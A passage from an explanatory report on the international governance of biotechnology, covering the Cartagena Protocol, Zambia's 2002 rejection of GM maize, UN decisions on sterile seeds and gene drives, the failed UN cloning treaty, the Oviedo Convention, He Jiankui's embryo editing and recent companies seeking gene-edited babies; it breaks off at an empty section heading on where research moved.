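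Compliance remains on the parties' agenda. A preparatory session in Nairobi sent the October 2026 conference a recommendation on reviewing how countries carry out the Protocol, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). The parties met in Yerevan, Armenia, alongside members of the parent convention. On 23 October they adopted eight decisions under the Protocol, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026), which cites the International Institute for Sustainable Development for the count. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists a decision on assessing the risks of LMOs among those of the whole conference.

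### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002 drought and failed harvests left more than two million Zambians short of food. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, brought in American maize, some of it genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa refused it in August, saying that hunger was no justification for giving his people poison. He then sent Zambian scientists abroad to investigate, and after they advised caution he confirmed the refusal in October. The agency had to remove the maize and find unmodified grain. The mass starvation that many had predicted did not follow, though hungry people broke into at least one store holding the rejected maize.

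The Protocol was not yet in force, and Zambia did not join until 2004, so the treaty neither authorised nor caused the refusal. The episode still became the standard example in arguments about how precautionary rules affect poor countries.

Zambia's defenders see the decision as an exercise of sovereignty. The country had no biosafety law and no laboratory able to check the grain. Zambians eat maize at most meals, so they would have eaten far more of it than Americans do, and farmers would have planted some of the kernels. Donors could have given cash to buy unmodified maize in the region, as the EU did. In the defenders' view, the United States did not need to impose this choice on a hungry country.

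American officials blamed Europe. They said Zambia feared losing European customers if modified maize spread to its fields, and that European governments and campaigners had made a food Americans ate every day seem dangerous. The United States made a similar argument in its WTO complaint. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg develops it in *Starved for Science* (2008), where he argues that European aid, campaign groups and export markets together led African governments to regulate modified crops so strictly that farmers could not get them.

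Concern about exports does not fully explain Zambia's refusal. Milled maize cannot grow, so milling would have protected Zambia's fields and its exports. Zimbabwe, Malawi and Mozambique, which also sold food to Europe, accepted modified maize on condition that it was milled. Zambia refused it even as flour, so its leaders must also have been worried about health. UN agencies had told them that the maize was unlikely to be harmful. European attitudes may well have made that advice less believable, but they did not determine Zambia's decision, since its neighbours heard the same arguments and accepted the milled maize.

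### Biosafety laws in Africa

African governments were slow to approve modified crops in the years that followed. Oliva and Zarrilli list 22 countries that grew them in 2006, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. It had passed its own law in 1997, before the Protocol existed. Many other African countries started from a model law that the African Union issued in 2001, which was in some respects stricter than European law. The model law made whoever introduced a modified organism liable for harm without proof of fault. In the same period, the UN's environment programme helped more than 100 countries worldwide draft biosafety rules, and European donors paid for some of the African work.

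This supports part of Paarlberg's case, because European money and advice did shape the laws. But African governments did more than copy Europe. Ethiopia spoke for the Like-Minded Group in Montreal, and that group had asked for tougher terms than the EU on several points. Developing countries had wanted a protocol when most richer governments did not.

Outcomes later varied by country. Burkina Faso, a party to the Protocol, began growing modified cotton in 2008 and gave it up in 2016 because the fibres were too short, not because of biosafety rules. Nigeria passed a biosafety law in 2015, then approved an insect-resistant cotton in 2018 and a cowpea in 2019. Kenya had a law by 2009 but banned imports of modified food in 2012, after a French study, since retracted, linked modified maize to tumours in rats. It lifted the ban in 2022, and opponents challenged the decision in court. Uganda's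 parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a version with strict liability in 2018, but President Yoweri Museveni declined to sign either.

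## UN decisions on sterile seeds and gene drives

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Cartagena Protocol's parent treaty, have also made decisions about two technologies before anyone released them. In 2000 their conference recommended that governments not approve seeds engineered to produce sterile offspring until better evidence existed, and no company has ever sold such seeds. In 2016 campaigners asked the conference for a moratorium on gene drives. Governments refused, but in 2018 they agreed on conditions for releasing gene drives. The conference worded the 2000 and 2018 decisions as requests, so they do not bind governments as a treaty does.

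### How sterile seeds work

In March 1998 Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton-seed company, and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to stop farmers from replanting part of their harvest. Campaigners nicknamed it "Terminator". The patent describes three added genes:

- The first makes a toxin that kills the seed's embryo. Its genetic switch turns on only when a seed is nearly ripe, and a piece of DNA between the switch and the gene keeps the switch from working.
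- The second makes an enzyme that can cut out that piece of DNA.
- The third makes a protein that keeps the second gene turned off.

While all three are in place, the plants are fertile and the company can multiply its seed. Before selling the seed, the company soaks it in tetracycline, an antibiotic that disables the third gene's protein. The enzyme then cuts out the blocking DNA. The farmer's crop grows normally, but the embryos in its seeds die as the seeds ripen. The farmer can sell or eat the harvest but cannot grow another crop from it.

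The companies wanted sterile seeds for crops such as soya, wheat and cotton, which farmers can replant from saved seed, especially in countries where seed patents were hard to enforce. Supporters added that sterility would keep modified crops from spreading. Critics answered that pollen would carry the toxin gene into neighbouring fields and kill some of the seed that neighbours meant to save. Both claims are plausible, because the toxin would kill the cross-pollinated seeds and so keep the gene from persisting in those fields. The larger objection was economic, because many poor farmers depend on saved seed and could not afford to buy new seed every year.

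### Why no company sold them

Public anger influenced seed companies before the UN acted. In October 1999 Monsanto, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in a letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that it would not commercialise sterile seeds. AstraZeneca made a similar promise that year. The conference adopted decision V/5 in May 2000.

Decision V/5 recommends that governments not approve field tests of sterile seeds "until appropriate scientific data can justify such testing". It also recommends strictly controlled assessments of the effects on ecology, farmers' livelihoods, food security and health before governments approve sales. Campaigners called this a de facto moratorium. The recommendation had no end date, and no body was responsible for judging when the data were good enough.

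At a preparatory meeting in Spain in January 2006, Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported wording that would have let governments assess sterile seeds case by case. Farmers' groups protested at the full conference in Curitiba, Brazil, that March. Governments dropped the wording and reaffirmed decision V/5.

The UN decision cannot be the main reason that nobody sold sterile seeds. The United States had not joined the Convention, so Delta and Pine Land could have tested and sold them there. India announced in 1998 that it would keep the seeds out, and banned them by law in 2001. Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007 and still did not use the technology, although when it later restated its pledge not to, it mentioned only food crops.

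Weak commercial interest explains part of this. Farmers already buy hybrid maize seed every year because its offspring yield less, and American companies could sue farmers who replanted patented soybeans. No company had shown that the three genes worked reliably together in a field. The patent expired in 2015, and nobody has sold a product based on it since. But Delta and Pine Land kept developing the technology after Monsanto's promise, so at least one company expected to make money from it. Most likely, public anger made the seeds a liability for the large companies, which gave them up easily because they had other ways to protect their sales. The UN decision mattered more in 2006, when governments that wanted looser rules would have had to overturn an agreed text.

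### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally has two copies of each chromosome and passes one to each offspring, so a gene on only one copy reaches about half of them. Some natural genes reach more than half. Researchers can now build such genes with CRISPR by inserting DNA for the cutting enzyme and its guide molecule into the chromosome at the spot where the enzyme cuts. When an insect inherits this DNA, called a gene drive, from one parent, the enzyme cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the intact chromosome, including the drive. If this happens in the cells that become eggs and sperm, nearly all the insect's offspring inherit the drive.

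Suppose that 1% of the copies of a chromosome in a large mosquito population carry a gene drive. Assume also that the mosquitoes mate at random, the copying never fails and the drive does no harm. A mosquito can then pass on a drive-free chromosome only if it inherited one from each parent. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, so the drive's share rises to about 2% in the next generation. The drive-free share is squared again in each later generation.

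| Generation | Share with the drive | Share with an ordinary gene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 1% |
| 4 | 15% | 1% |
| 5 | 28% | 1% |
| 6 | 47% | 1% |
| 7 | 72% | 1% |
| 8 | 92% | 1% |
| 9 | 99% | 1% |

Real drives spread less smoothly because insects have to travel and because a cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive. That repair can change the sequence so that the enzyme can no longer cut it. If the drive harms the insects that carry it, natural selection then favours the resistant chromosomes.

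Some gene drives add a trait, such as resistance to the malaria parasite, while others are meant to shrink a population. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported a drive that disrupts a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally. Females with two copies of the drive are sterile, but males and most females with one copy can still breed, so the drive becomes common before it shrinks the population much. In two laboratory cages it reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and both populations collapsed.

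### The arguments over release

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and mosquitoes are becoming resistant to the insecticides used on bed nets. A gene drive in mosquitoes could reach villages that health workers seldom visit and would keep working without anyone paying for it again. Conservationists have considered drives against invasive rats and mice on islands. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) argues that existing conservation methods are often costly, hard to scale and insufficient on their own to reverse the loss of species.

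Opponents point out that nobody can recall a gene drive, that it can spread across borders, and that removing a species could harm others in ways a cage experiment would not show. ETC Group (2016) called gene drives "a risky new genetic extinction technology". Field trials are the hardest problem because, unlike a test plot of maize, which a researcher can destroy, a small release of an effective drive may become a full release. Supporters propose starting with modified insects that carry no drive, then moving to isolated places such as islands. Some laboratories are also developing drives that die out after several generations. These steps reduce the problem, but somebody must still approve the first release of a drive that can spread on its own.

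### The refused moratorium and the conditions of 2018

More than 160 campaign groups called for a moratorium on gene drives before the conference met in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016. GMWatch (2016) reported that Germany's environment minister, Barbara Hendricks, had written that she would not support releasing gene drives. Some countries at the meeting also favoured a moratorium, but the final agreement only urged caution in field tests, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. The conference works by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a moratorium.

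Andrea Crisanti, who was developing gene drives against malaria at Imperial College, told the magazine that a moratorium "would have been a disaster". He and others expected it to scare away funders and prevent field tests. Campaigners valued even a non-binding text because a foundation may not want to pay for work that a UN conference has asked governments to stop.

In 2014, governments under the Convention on Biological Diversity urged one another to approve field trials of synthetic biology products only after a suitable risk assessment. Synthetic biology is the Convention's term for newer methods of designing or altering living things. In 2016, in the Convention's *Synthetic biology*, governments noted that the 2014 advice could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

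Governments went further in November 2018, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. An earlier draft had included, in brackets, a call to refrain from releasing gene drives. The African Union had endorsed research on them for malaria control that year, and several African governments opposed a ban. The final text, decision 14/19, asks governments to consider a release, even an experimental one, only when three conditions hold:

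- Somebody has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment of the particular case.
- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, as appropriate.
- Where appropriate, the authorities have "sought or obtained" the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

The third condition is the weakest. It only requires a government to seek a community's consent, so a government can meet it even if the community refuses. The requirement is also subject to national circumstances and law. GMWatch (2018) nevertheless expected a delay in practice, because governments had also agreed to start work on guidance for assessing the risks, which would take years. The guidance ultimately took six years.

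A government can decide for itself whether it has met all three conditions, since no international body checks the assessment. The text of Decision V/5 was stricter, because it recommended that governments withhold approval by default. The difference probably has more to do with politics than with danger. Sterile seeds would mainly have protected companies' revenue, whereas gene drives had the support of malaria researchers, large foundations and governments of countries where malaria kills many people.

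### From risk guidance to an action plan

In November 2024, in Cali, Colombia, the Cartagena Protocol's members adopted voluntary guidance on assessing organisms with gene drives. In its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the guidance as part of "a turning point". The guidance gives national regulators questions to work through. This suits supporters because regulators with a method are better able to approve trials, as well as to refuse them.

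The Convention's own conference made a separate decision in Cali about how closely to monitor new technology. In 2022 it had set up regular "horizon scanning", in which experts look for new developments and assess them before they reach the market. According to the Third World Network, an expert group studied five priority topics, including the integration of AI with synthetic biology. An AI model trained on biological data can propose new proteins or genetic sequences faster than regulators can review them.

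Decision 16/21, recorded in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2024), shifted the emphasis to helping countries build their skills and gain access to the technology. It ordered a plan for doing so and replaced the expert group with a new one. Critics thought this cut back the early-warning process before its usefulness was clear. The new group met in 2026 and had trouble analysing recent developments, partly because it was unclear which applications counted, according to its report for the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026).

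### Target Malaria and the halt in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College and funded mostly by the Gates Foundation, planned to reach a gene-drive release in stages. In July 2019 its partners in Burkina Faso released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes in the village of Bana. These were the first genetically modified mosquitoes released in Africa, and they carried no gene drive. The release was meant to train staff, gather data and test the country's approval system.

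The next stage used males that father mostly sons. These males also carried no gene drive, so the trait fades from the population after a few generations. Researchers released some of them in August 2025 with the approval of the national biosafety agency. Within about a week, the authorities sealed the laboratories that housed the insects. On 22 August the government ordered Target Malaria to stop all activities in the country and said it would have the samples destroyed. Local groups had campaigned against the project for years, and the military government was suspicious of foreign-funded organisations.

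The UN's 2018 conditions on gene drives had nothing to do with the halt, because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive. One government stopped the work within days, after its own regulator had approved it, without any treaty or conference decision.

Research continued elsewhere in Africa, and Target Malaria also had partners in Uganda and Ghana. In December 2025 a separate team from Imperial College and Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute reported engineering mosquitoes in Tanzania that hinder the development of malaria parasites taken from local patients. The insects had parts of a gene drive but could not spread the trait on their own, and the team kept them in a secure laboratory. Another group, from the University of California, has been preparing for possible trials on the islands of São Tomé and Príncipe. Researchers have usually given about 2030 as the earliest date for releasing a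 full gene drive, and nobody is known to have released an engineered one.

### The conservation union's vote

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) brings together governments, public agencies and more than a thousand private and indigenous organisations. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they influence conservation funders and officials. In 2016 its members told the union not to support or endorse gene drive research until it had assessed gene drives, and GMWatch called this a de facto moratorium.

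In October 2025, IUCN members meeting in Abu Dhabi considered Motion 133, which proposed a wider moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems, whether or not the change involved a gene drive. They accepted five amendments and then narrowly rejected the motion. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) list it as "not approved". Under IUCN's rules, a motion needs a majority among governments and their agencies and a separate majority among the other members, so either group can defeat it alone.

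The same congress adopted a policy under which the union judges each use of synthetic biology on its own merits. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, welcomed the policy as balanced in its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) but said it was "not a blanket endorsement". The policy still removes an obstacle for researchers who want to protect threatened species, because the union can now consider their projects.

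### The 2026 draft and the Yerevan decision

Governments returned to the subject in Nairobi in July 2026, when they considered a proposal for another expert group. The group would assess five topics: AI and computational biology, cleaning up pollution and waste, artificial cells and synthetic genomes, engineering microbial communities, and uses in conservation. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research wanted countries to get help developing and using the technology "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises". The Third World Network wanted all five topics assessed. Target Malaria's report on the talks, *CBD SBSTTA-28*, describes repeated support for case-by-case assessment but continuing disagreement about precaution and horizon scanning.

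The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the draft that came out of Nairobi on 1 August, left the main choices undecided, in brackets. One version of a paragraph would set up the expert group, with AI among its possible topics, while the alternative stated that a new group "is not necessary". Delegates had not agreed whether to "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach or only "remind" them to, or whether to add that the approach should be science-based. They also had not settled whether the conference should adopt the action plan or just take note of it.

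They did agree to ask for a review of everything the Convention had done on synthetic biology since 2010. The draft scheduled the review for the conference after next, probably in 2030. The draft's main paragraphs do not name gene drives, but they refer to the 2018 decision, so the conditions for releases were not up for renegotiation.

The conference met in Yerevan from 19 to 31 October 2026 and adopted a decision on synthetic biology. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing announcement lists the decision but gives no details, so it does not show whether governments kept the expert group or whether the group will study AI. In any case, national governments would still decide whether to allow a particular release, because the group would only advise the conference.

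### Who claims the right to decide

Governments that support gene-drive research argue that a country losing children to malaria should make its own choice, rather than have campaigners from countries without malaria make it. Burkina Faso exercised the same right when it ended the research. A country's decision to allow or end the research does not bind its neighbours. Burkina Faso borders six countries, and mosquitoes cross those borders freely. If a drive spread from one country into another, the Cartagena Protocol would require a member government to warn its neighbours of likely serious harm, but would not give them a veto.

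Indigenous peoples and local communities want their own say in these decisions. In IIFB (2026), the forum that represents indigenous peoples at the Convention proposed adding social, economic and cultural effects on them to the expert group's topics. At Yerevan, governments agreed on operating rules for a permanent body on indigenous peoples and local communities. The body gives them a regular place in the talks but no power to stop a release. Consent is also hard to define for an organism that spreads. A researcher can ask one village for consent, but a successful gene drive would reach thousands of others that had not been asked.

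Critics also distrust the experts who advise governments. In 2017 campaigners published emails showing that a public relations firm with Gates Foundation money had recruited scientists to take part in the Convention's online discussion of synthetic biology. The firm had not disclosed its role, though many of the scientists had relevant knowledge and opponents had also organised their own supporters. In 2018 governments adopted a procedure for handling conflicts of interest in expert groups. The Third World Network now wants the procedure to cover hired consultants too.

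## Bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing

More than three years of talks at the United Nations ended in 2005 without a treaty against cloning people, although no government there argued for it. Heritable genome editing has had firmer legal limits, at least in Europe, where a binding convention forbids it. The only scientist known to have broken the worldwide norm against such editing is He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist who edited embryos that became three children, the first two born in 2018.

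### Reproductive and therapeutic cloning

Both kinds of human cloning use the method that produced Dolly the sheep to create an embryo with the same DNA as the person being copied. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer the embryo to a woman's womb so that she could give birth to a baby. In therapeutic cloning, also called research cloning, the embryo stays in the laboratory, and after about five days scientists remove its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. These cells can develop into any tissue, and researchers hoped to use them to grow replacement tissue that a patient's immune system would accept as its own.

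People who give an embryo the moral status of a person may consider therapeutic cloning worse than reproductive cloning, because it creates a life in order to end it, while others may see it as promising medicine. Governments were divided in the same way.

### How the UN treaty failed

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, and in December the UN General Assembly set up a committee to work out what it should cover. The two governments left out therapeutic cloning because they thought a full ban could not win consensus and wanted a first treaty to build on later, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*. C-Fam's *UN Begins Considering "Clone and Kill" Convention* quotes Christian Müch, a German legal adviser, who said he shared the concern about therapeutic cloning but gave a more urgent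 reason for leaving it out: "we want to win the race against irresponsible scientists". In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a small religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned baby, but it never produced any evidence.

Costa Rica drafted a rival treaty against all human cloning. By the autumn of 2003, 45 states, including the United States, Italy, Spain, Nigeria and the Philippines, had sponsored a resolution backing this approach, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings*. Belgium and 13 other states, including Britain, China and Japan, sponsored a competing text that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide about therapeutic cloning.

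Supporters of the total ban objected that a narrow treaty would let laboratories make cloned embryos but forbid anyone to implant them, which would in effect require that the embryos be destroyed. They also doubted that anyone could stop a doctor from implanting an embryo once it existed. But a narrow treaty would have left every country free to ban therapeutic cloning at home. Britain, China and other countries whose scientists wanted to do the research would probably have refused to join a total ban.

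On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. France and Germany voted to postpone their own project, while the United States and Costa Rica voted to continue. Supporters of the narrow treaty apparently preferred a delay to the risk of losing to the broad one. The General Assembly cut the delay to one year, but neither side changed its mind. In November 2004 the legal committee turned to a non-binding declaration, as McCook reported in *UN proposes cloning compromise*.

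### The declaration of March 2005

The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that opposes therapeutic cloning can read this as saying that all cloning is incompatible with dignity, while another can read it as covering only the forms that are. France and Germany had begun the process, but France voted against the declaration and Germany voted for it.

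The Bush administration claimed the vote as a victory. Britain and other countries that allowed therapeutic cloning said it would make no difference to their research, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, and they were right. Britain had licensed its first therapeutic cloning project in 2004, and a team in Newcastle announced a cloned embryo two months after the vote. Sweden voted no and changed its law in April 2005 to permit the research. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2003, but it voted no in 2005 after a change of government and legalised therapeutic cloning in 2007. Australia voted yes but legalised it in December 2006. France and Canada voted no, although both had outlawed the research in 2004.

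The United States had pushed hardest for a worldwide ban but never passed a federal one. The House of Representatives approved bills against all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, partly because senators, too, disagreed about therapeutic cloning.

The dispute soon lost most of its practical importance. In 2007 researchers in Japan and the United States turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and most laboratories lost interest in therapeutic cloning. The negotiators could not have foreseen this when they let their disagreement over therapeutic cloning prevent a ban on reproductive cloning that nearly all of them supported.

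### The Council of Europe's cloning protocol

The Council of Europe had already adopted a binding protocol on human cloning, which opened for signature in January 1998 and took effect in 2001. It prohibits any attempt to create "a human being genetically identical to another human being", whether living or dead. About two dozen countries have ratified it.

The protocol's drafters avoided the dispute that later divided the UN by letting each country define "human being". The Netherlands, for example, declared that it took the term to mean only someone who has been born, so under its reading the protocol does not cover cloned embryos in a laboratory. Unlike the UN declaration, which is ambiguous throughout, the protocol is ambiguous only about embryos and clearly makes cloning a baby illegal.

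### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The protocol supplements the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention after the Spanish city where it opened for signature on 4 April 1997. The convention came into force on 1 December 1999, after five ratifications. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the "aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". Because the rule depends on the aim, it permits a liver treatment that might accidentally alter a few of the patient's sperm cells, but forbids editing an embryo so that its descendants inherit the change.

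About 30 of the Council's 46 members have ratified the convention, including France, Spain, Switzerland and Turkey. Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden signed but have not completed ratification. Britain never signed because it allows scientists to create embryos for research, which Article 18 prohibits. Germany never signed because it thought the convention gave too little protection to research subjects who cannot consent. Both nevertheless have their own laws against heritable editing. The United States and Japan could have joined but did not.

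The convention has no inspectors, but it requires each party to provide "appropriate sanctions" in national law. A scientist in France who edited an embryo to start a pregnancy would therefore face French prosecutors and penalties. The European Court of Human Rights can advise on what the convention means, but nobody can sue there for a breach of the convention alone.

CRISPR led the Council's bioethics committee to ask whether Article 13 was out of date. In June 2021 the committee concluded that the article needed clarifying but not changing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022). The 2022 clarifications state that the article also applies to research. The committee considered CRISPR directly and kept the ban, whereas the EU left its exemption for older plant mutations unrevised for years after CRISPR appeared.

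Countries outside Europe mostly reached the same position separately. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo (five with exceptions), and none expressly permitted it.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, who worked at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He fertilised the women's eggs and injected them with CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in 2018, and he presented the work that November at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. A third child was born to another couple in 2019.

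The children had little to gain from the edits. Clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the embryo, and He Jiankui's team did this. His own data suggested that one twin still had a working copy of the gene, so she would not be resistant even if the method worked as he hoped. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knew exactly what they would do. Scientists said the technology was too new for human reproduction and that the change amounted to enhancement, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025).

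Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 already prohibited altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction, but the penalties were weak and no criminal law dealt with edited embryos. He Jiankui's team forged an ethics approval and had other people take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive men, who could not lawfully receive fertility treatment. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of illegal medical practice, since neither he nor his two co-defendants were licensed doctors. It sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. His university had already dismissed him.

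He Jiankui was arrested after publicity exposed his work, which no inspection had detected. A journalist found the project in a clinical trial registry shortly before the summit, and He then released his own videos about the twins. Some foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had alerted the authorities. A less ambitious researcher might have stayed quiet, so there may be more such children than the three known.

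China then closed the legal gap. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal has faced up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In July 2024, a national ethics committee declared clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted" at present (Wang, *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing*, 2024).

The *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), issued by China's State Council, brought in new administrative penalties on 1 May 2026. It covers experiments on eggs, sperm or embryos that researchers then implant. It forbids clinical research on any technique that other rules prohibit or that raises "significant ethical issues", but does not list the illegal techniques. An institution that breaks this rule can be fined up to 10 million yuan, or 20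 times its illegal gains if these reach a million yuan. The people responsible may not do such research for at least ten years. Inspectors can enter research sites, copy records and seize equipment. The state also rewards whistleblowers whose reports prove true, which gives people in China a reason to speak up where He's confidants stayed silent.

He Jiankui left prison in 2022. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has returned to gene-editing research without government support.

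### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee within weeks of He's announcement. In July 2019, on the committee's advice, the WHO's director-general asked regulators everywhere not to allow further work of this kind until its implications had been properly considered. The committee published its governance framework and recommendations in July 2021.

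The framework is voluntary and covers ordinary gene therapy as well as heritable editing. It gives governments and institutions tools besides legislation, such as conditions on research grants, journal policies, professional licensing and patent licences. The committee also recommended an international registry of trials and a confidential way to report suspected illegal or unsafe work. Registries mainly record researchers who are willing to disclose their work, although one did help to expose He.

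At least one patent holder uses its licences in the way the committee suggested. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses some of the main editing tools, told the magazine Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable editing in people (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026). A company that broke this term could lose its licence even in a country with no law against heritable editing. Universities don't need a written licence for internal research, so the licences restrain companies more than academics like He.

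### The companies and the call for a ten-year moratorium

On 27 May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. According to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), they also called for stronger laws, and asked institutions to deny money and academic rewards to researchers who break the moratorium and to restrict their access to equipment and materials. The groups represent people who develop gene therapies for existing patients, so they have the expertise to judge the risks but also an interest in the matter. They warned that a premature attempt on embryos could damage the credibility of the whole field.

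Companies went ahead with their plans anyway. NPR (2025) reported that in August 2025 Manhattan Project, later called Manhattan Genomics, became the first company to announce publicly that it would try to develop gene-edited babies. Bootstrap Bio had similar ambitions and advertised the prospect of more intelligent children. Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic diseases.

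Two of the three companies had closed by April 2026, according to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, blamed its closure on a conflict between its founders and started another company, Origin Genomics. By September, Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoping to prove that the benefits for embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026).

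The main legal obstacle to heritable genome editing in the United States is a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has added to its annual spending bills for about a decade. A company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to begin a clinical trial. The paragraph forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification, so no such trial can legally start. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives kept the ban in the 2027 bill that it passed on 4 June 2026. Some observers had expected the Trump administration's preference for deregulation to put it at risk. Because the ban is part of a yearly budget, it lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents could end it without passing a law to legalise embryo editing.

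### Why so few people have broken the bans

No one is known to have cloned a person, even in the United States, which has no federal statute against reproductive cloning, though the FDA claims authority over it and some states ban it. The danger of cloning and the lack of demand for it explain this better than the law does. Dolly the cloned sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 females to get two healthy babies. Few parents would accept such odds, and most infertile couples have easier ways to have a child.

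Heritable editing has more plausible uses, but its strictly medical market is also small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing offers something new only when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. The number is larger elsewhere. In sub-Saharan Africa, potentially thousands of couples would pass on sickle cell disease to every child, but they are the least likely to be able to pay for fertility treatment. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, would eventually extend editing to couples with only a few embryos. Some entrepreneurs think the real market is enhancement, which could be far larger. But so many genes influence intelligence that editing a few might do little.

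The technique also remains dangerous. CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, or change them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result doesn't show that the rest are healthy. Base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, may cause fewer errors. But in human embryos it "fixes some mutations and creates others", according to a June 2026 headline listed by ISCT (2026). Amato estimated in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use, while the three societies that want a moratorium expect the necessary research to take much more than a decade.

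The effect of professional disapproval is harder to assess because the disapproval is partly a response to the danger. It did not stop He, who seems to have expected admiration. In 2019, after He's disgrace, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. Foreign scientists condemned the plan, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and Rebrikov did not go ahead. We can't tell from his case whether the scientists' condemnation or the ministry's position mattered more. Companies with private investors depend less on grants and journals than academics do, though they still need licensed clinics and skilled embryologists.

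Mitochondrial donation, a related treatment, gives better evidence about the effects of law. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Doctors replace a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, and daughters born this way can pass on the donor's DNA. The FDA had not cleared the treatment, so a New York doctor completed it in Mexico, where he said there were no rules, and a baby was born in April 2016. The American spending provision, which Congress first passed in December 2015, now blocks the treatment too. Britain legalised it under licence in 2015, which led to only a few births under close supervision. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight ten years later.

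So far, danger and low demand have probably done more than law to prevent human cloning and heritable editing. The laws have had few determined opponents, and the most determined one broke the rules. The laws should matter more as editing improves. If Congress dropped its provision and no company applied for a trial, that would point to danger or lack of demand as the real obstacle. If clinicians could reliably edit and check embryos but still refused to do so where it was legal, professional norms would be the likelier explanation.

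Preventive could provide a more direct test of the law's effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was considering work outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. If it ran a trial there with a method it was ready to use at home, American law would be the most likely reason for the move.

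## Effects on where research was done

Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops sent some research abroad, but most of the field research that Europe lost seems to have stopped altogether. Laboratory research and medical biotechnology largely stayed in Europe.

### The survey of 2003

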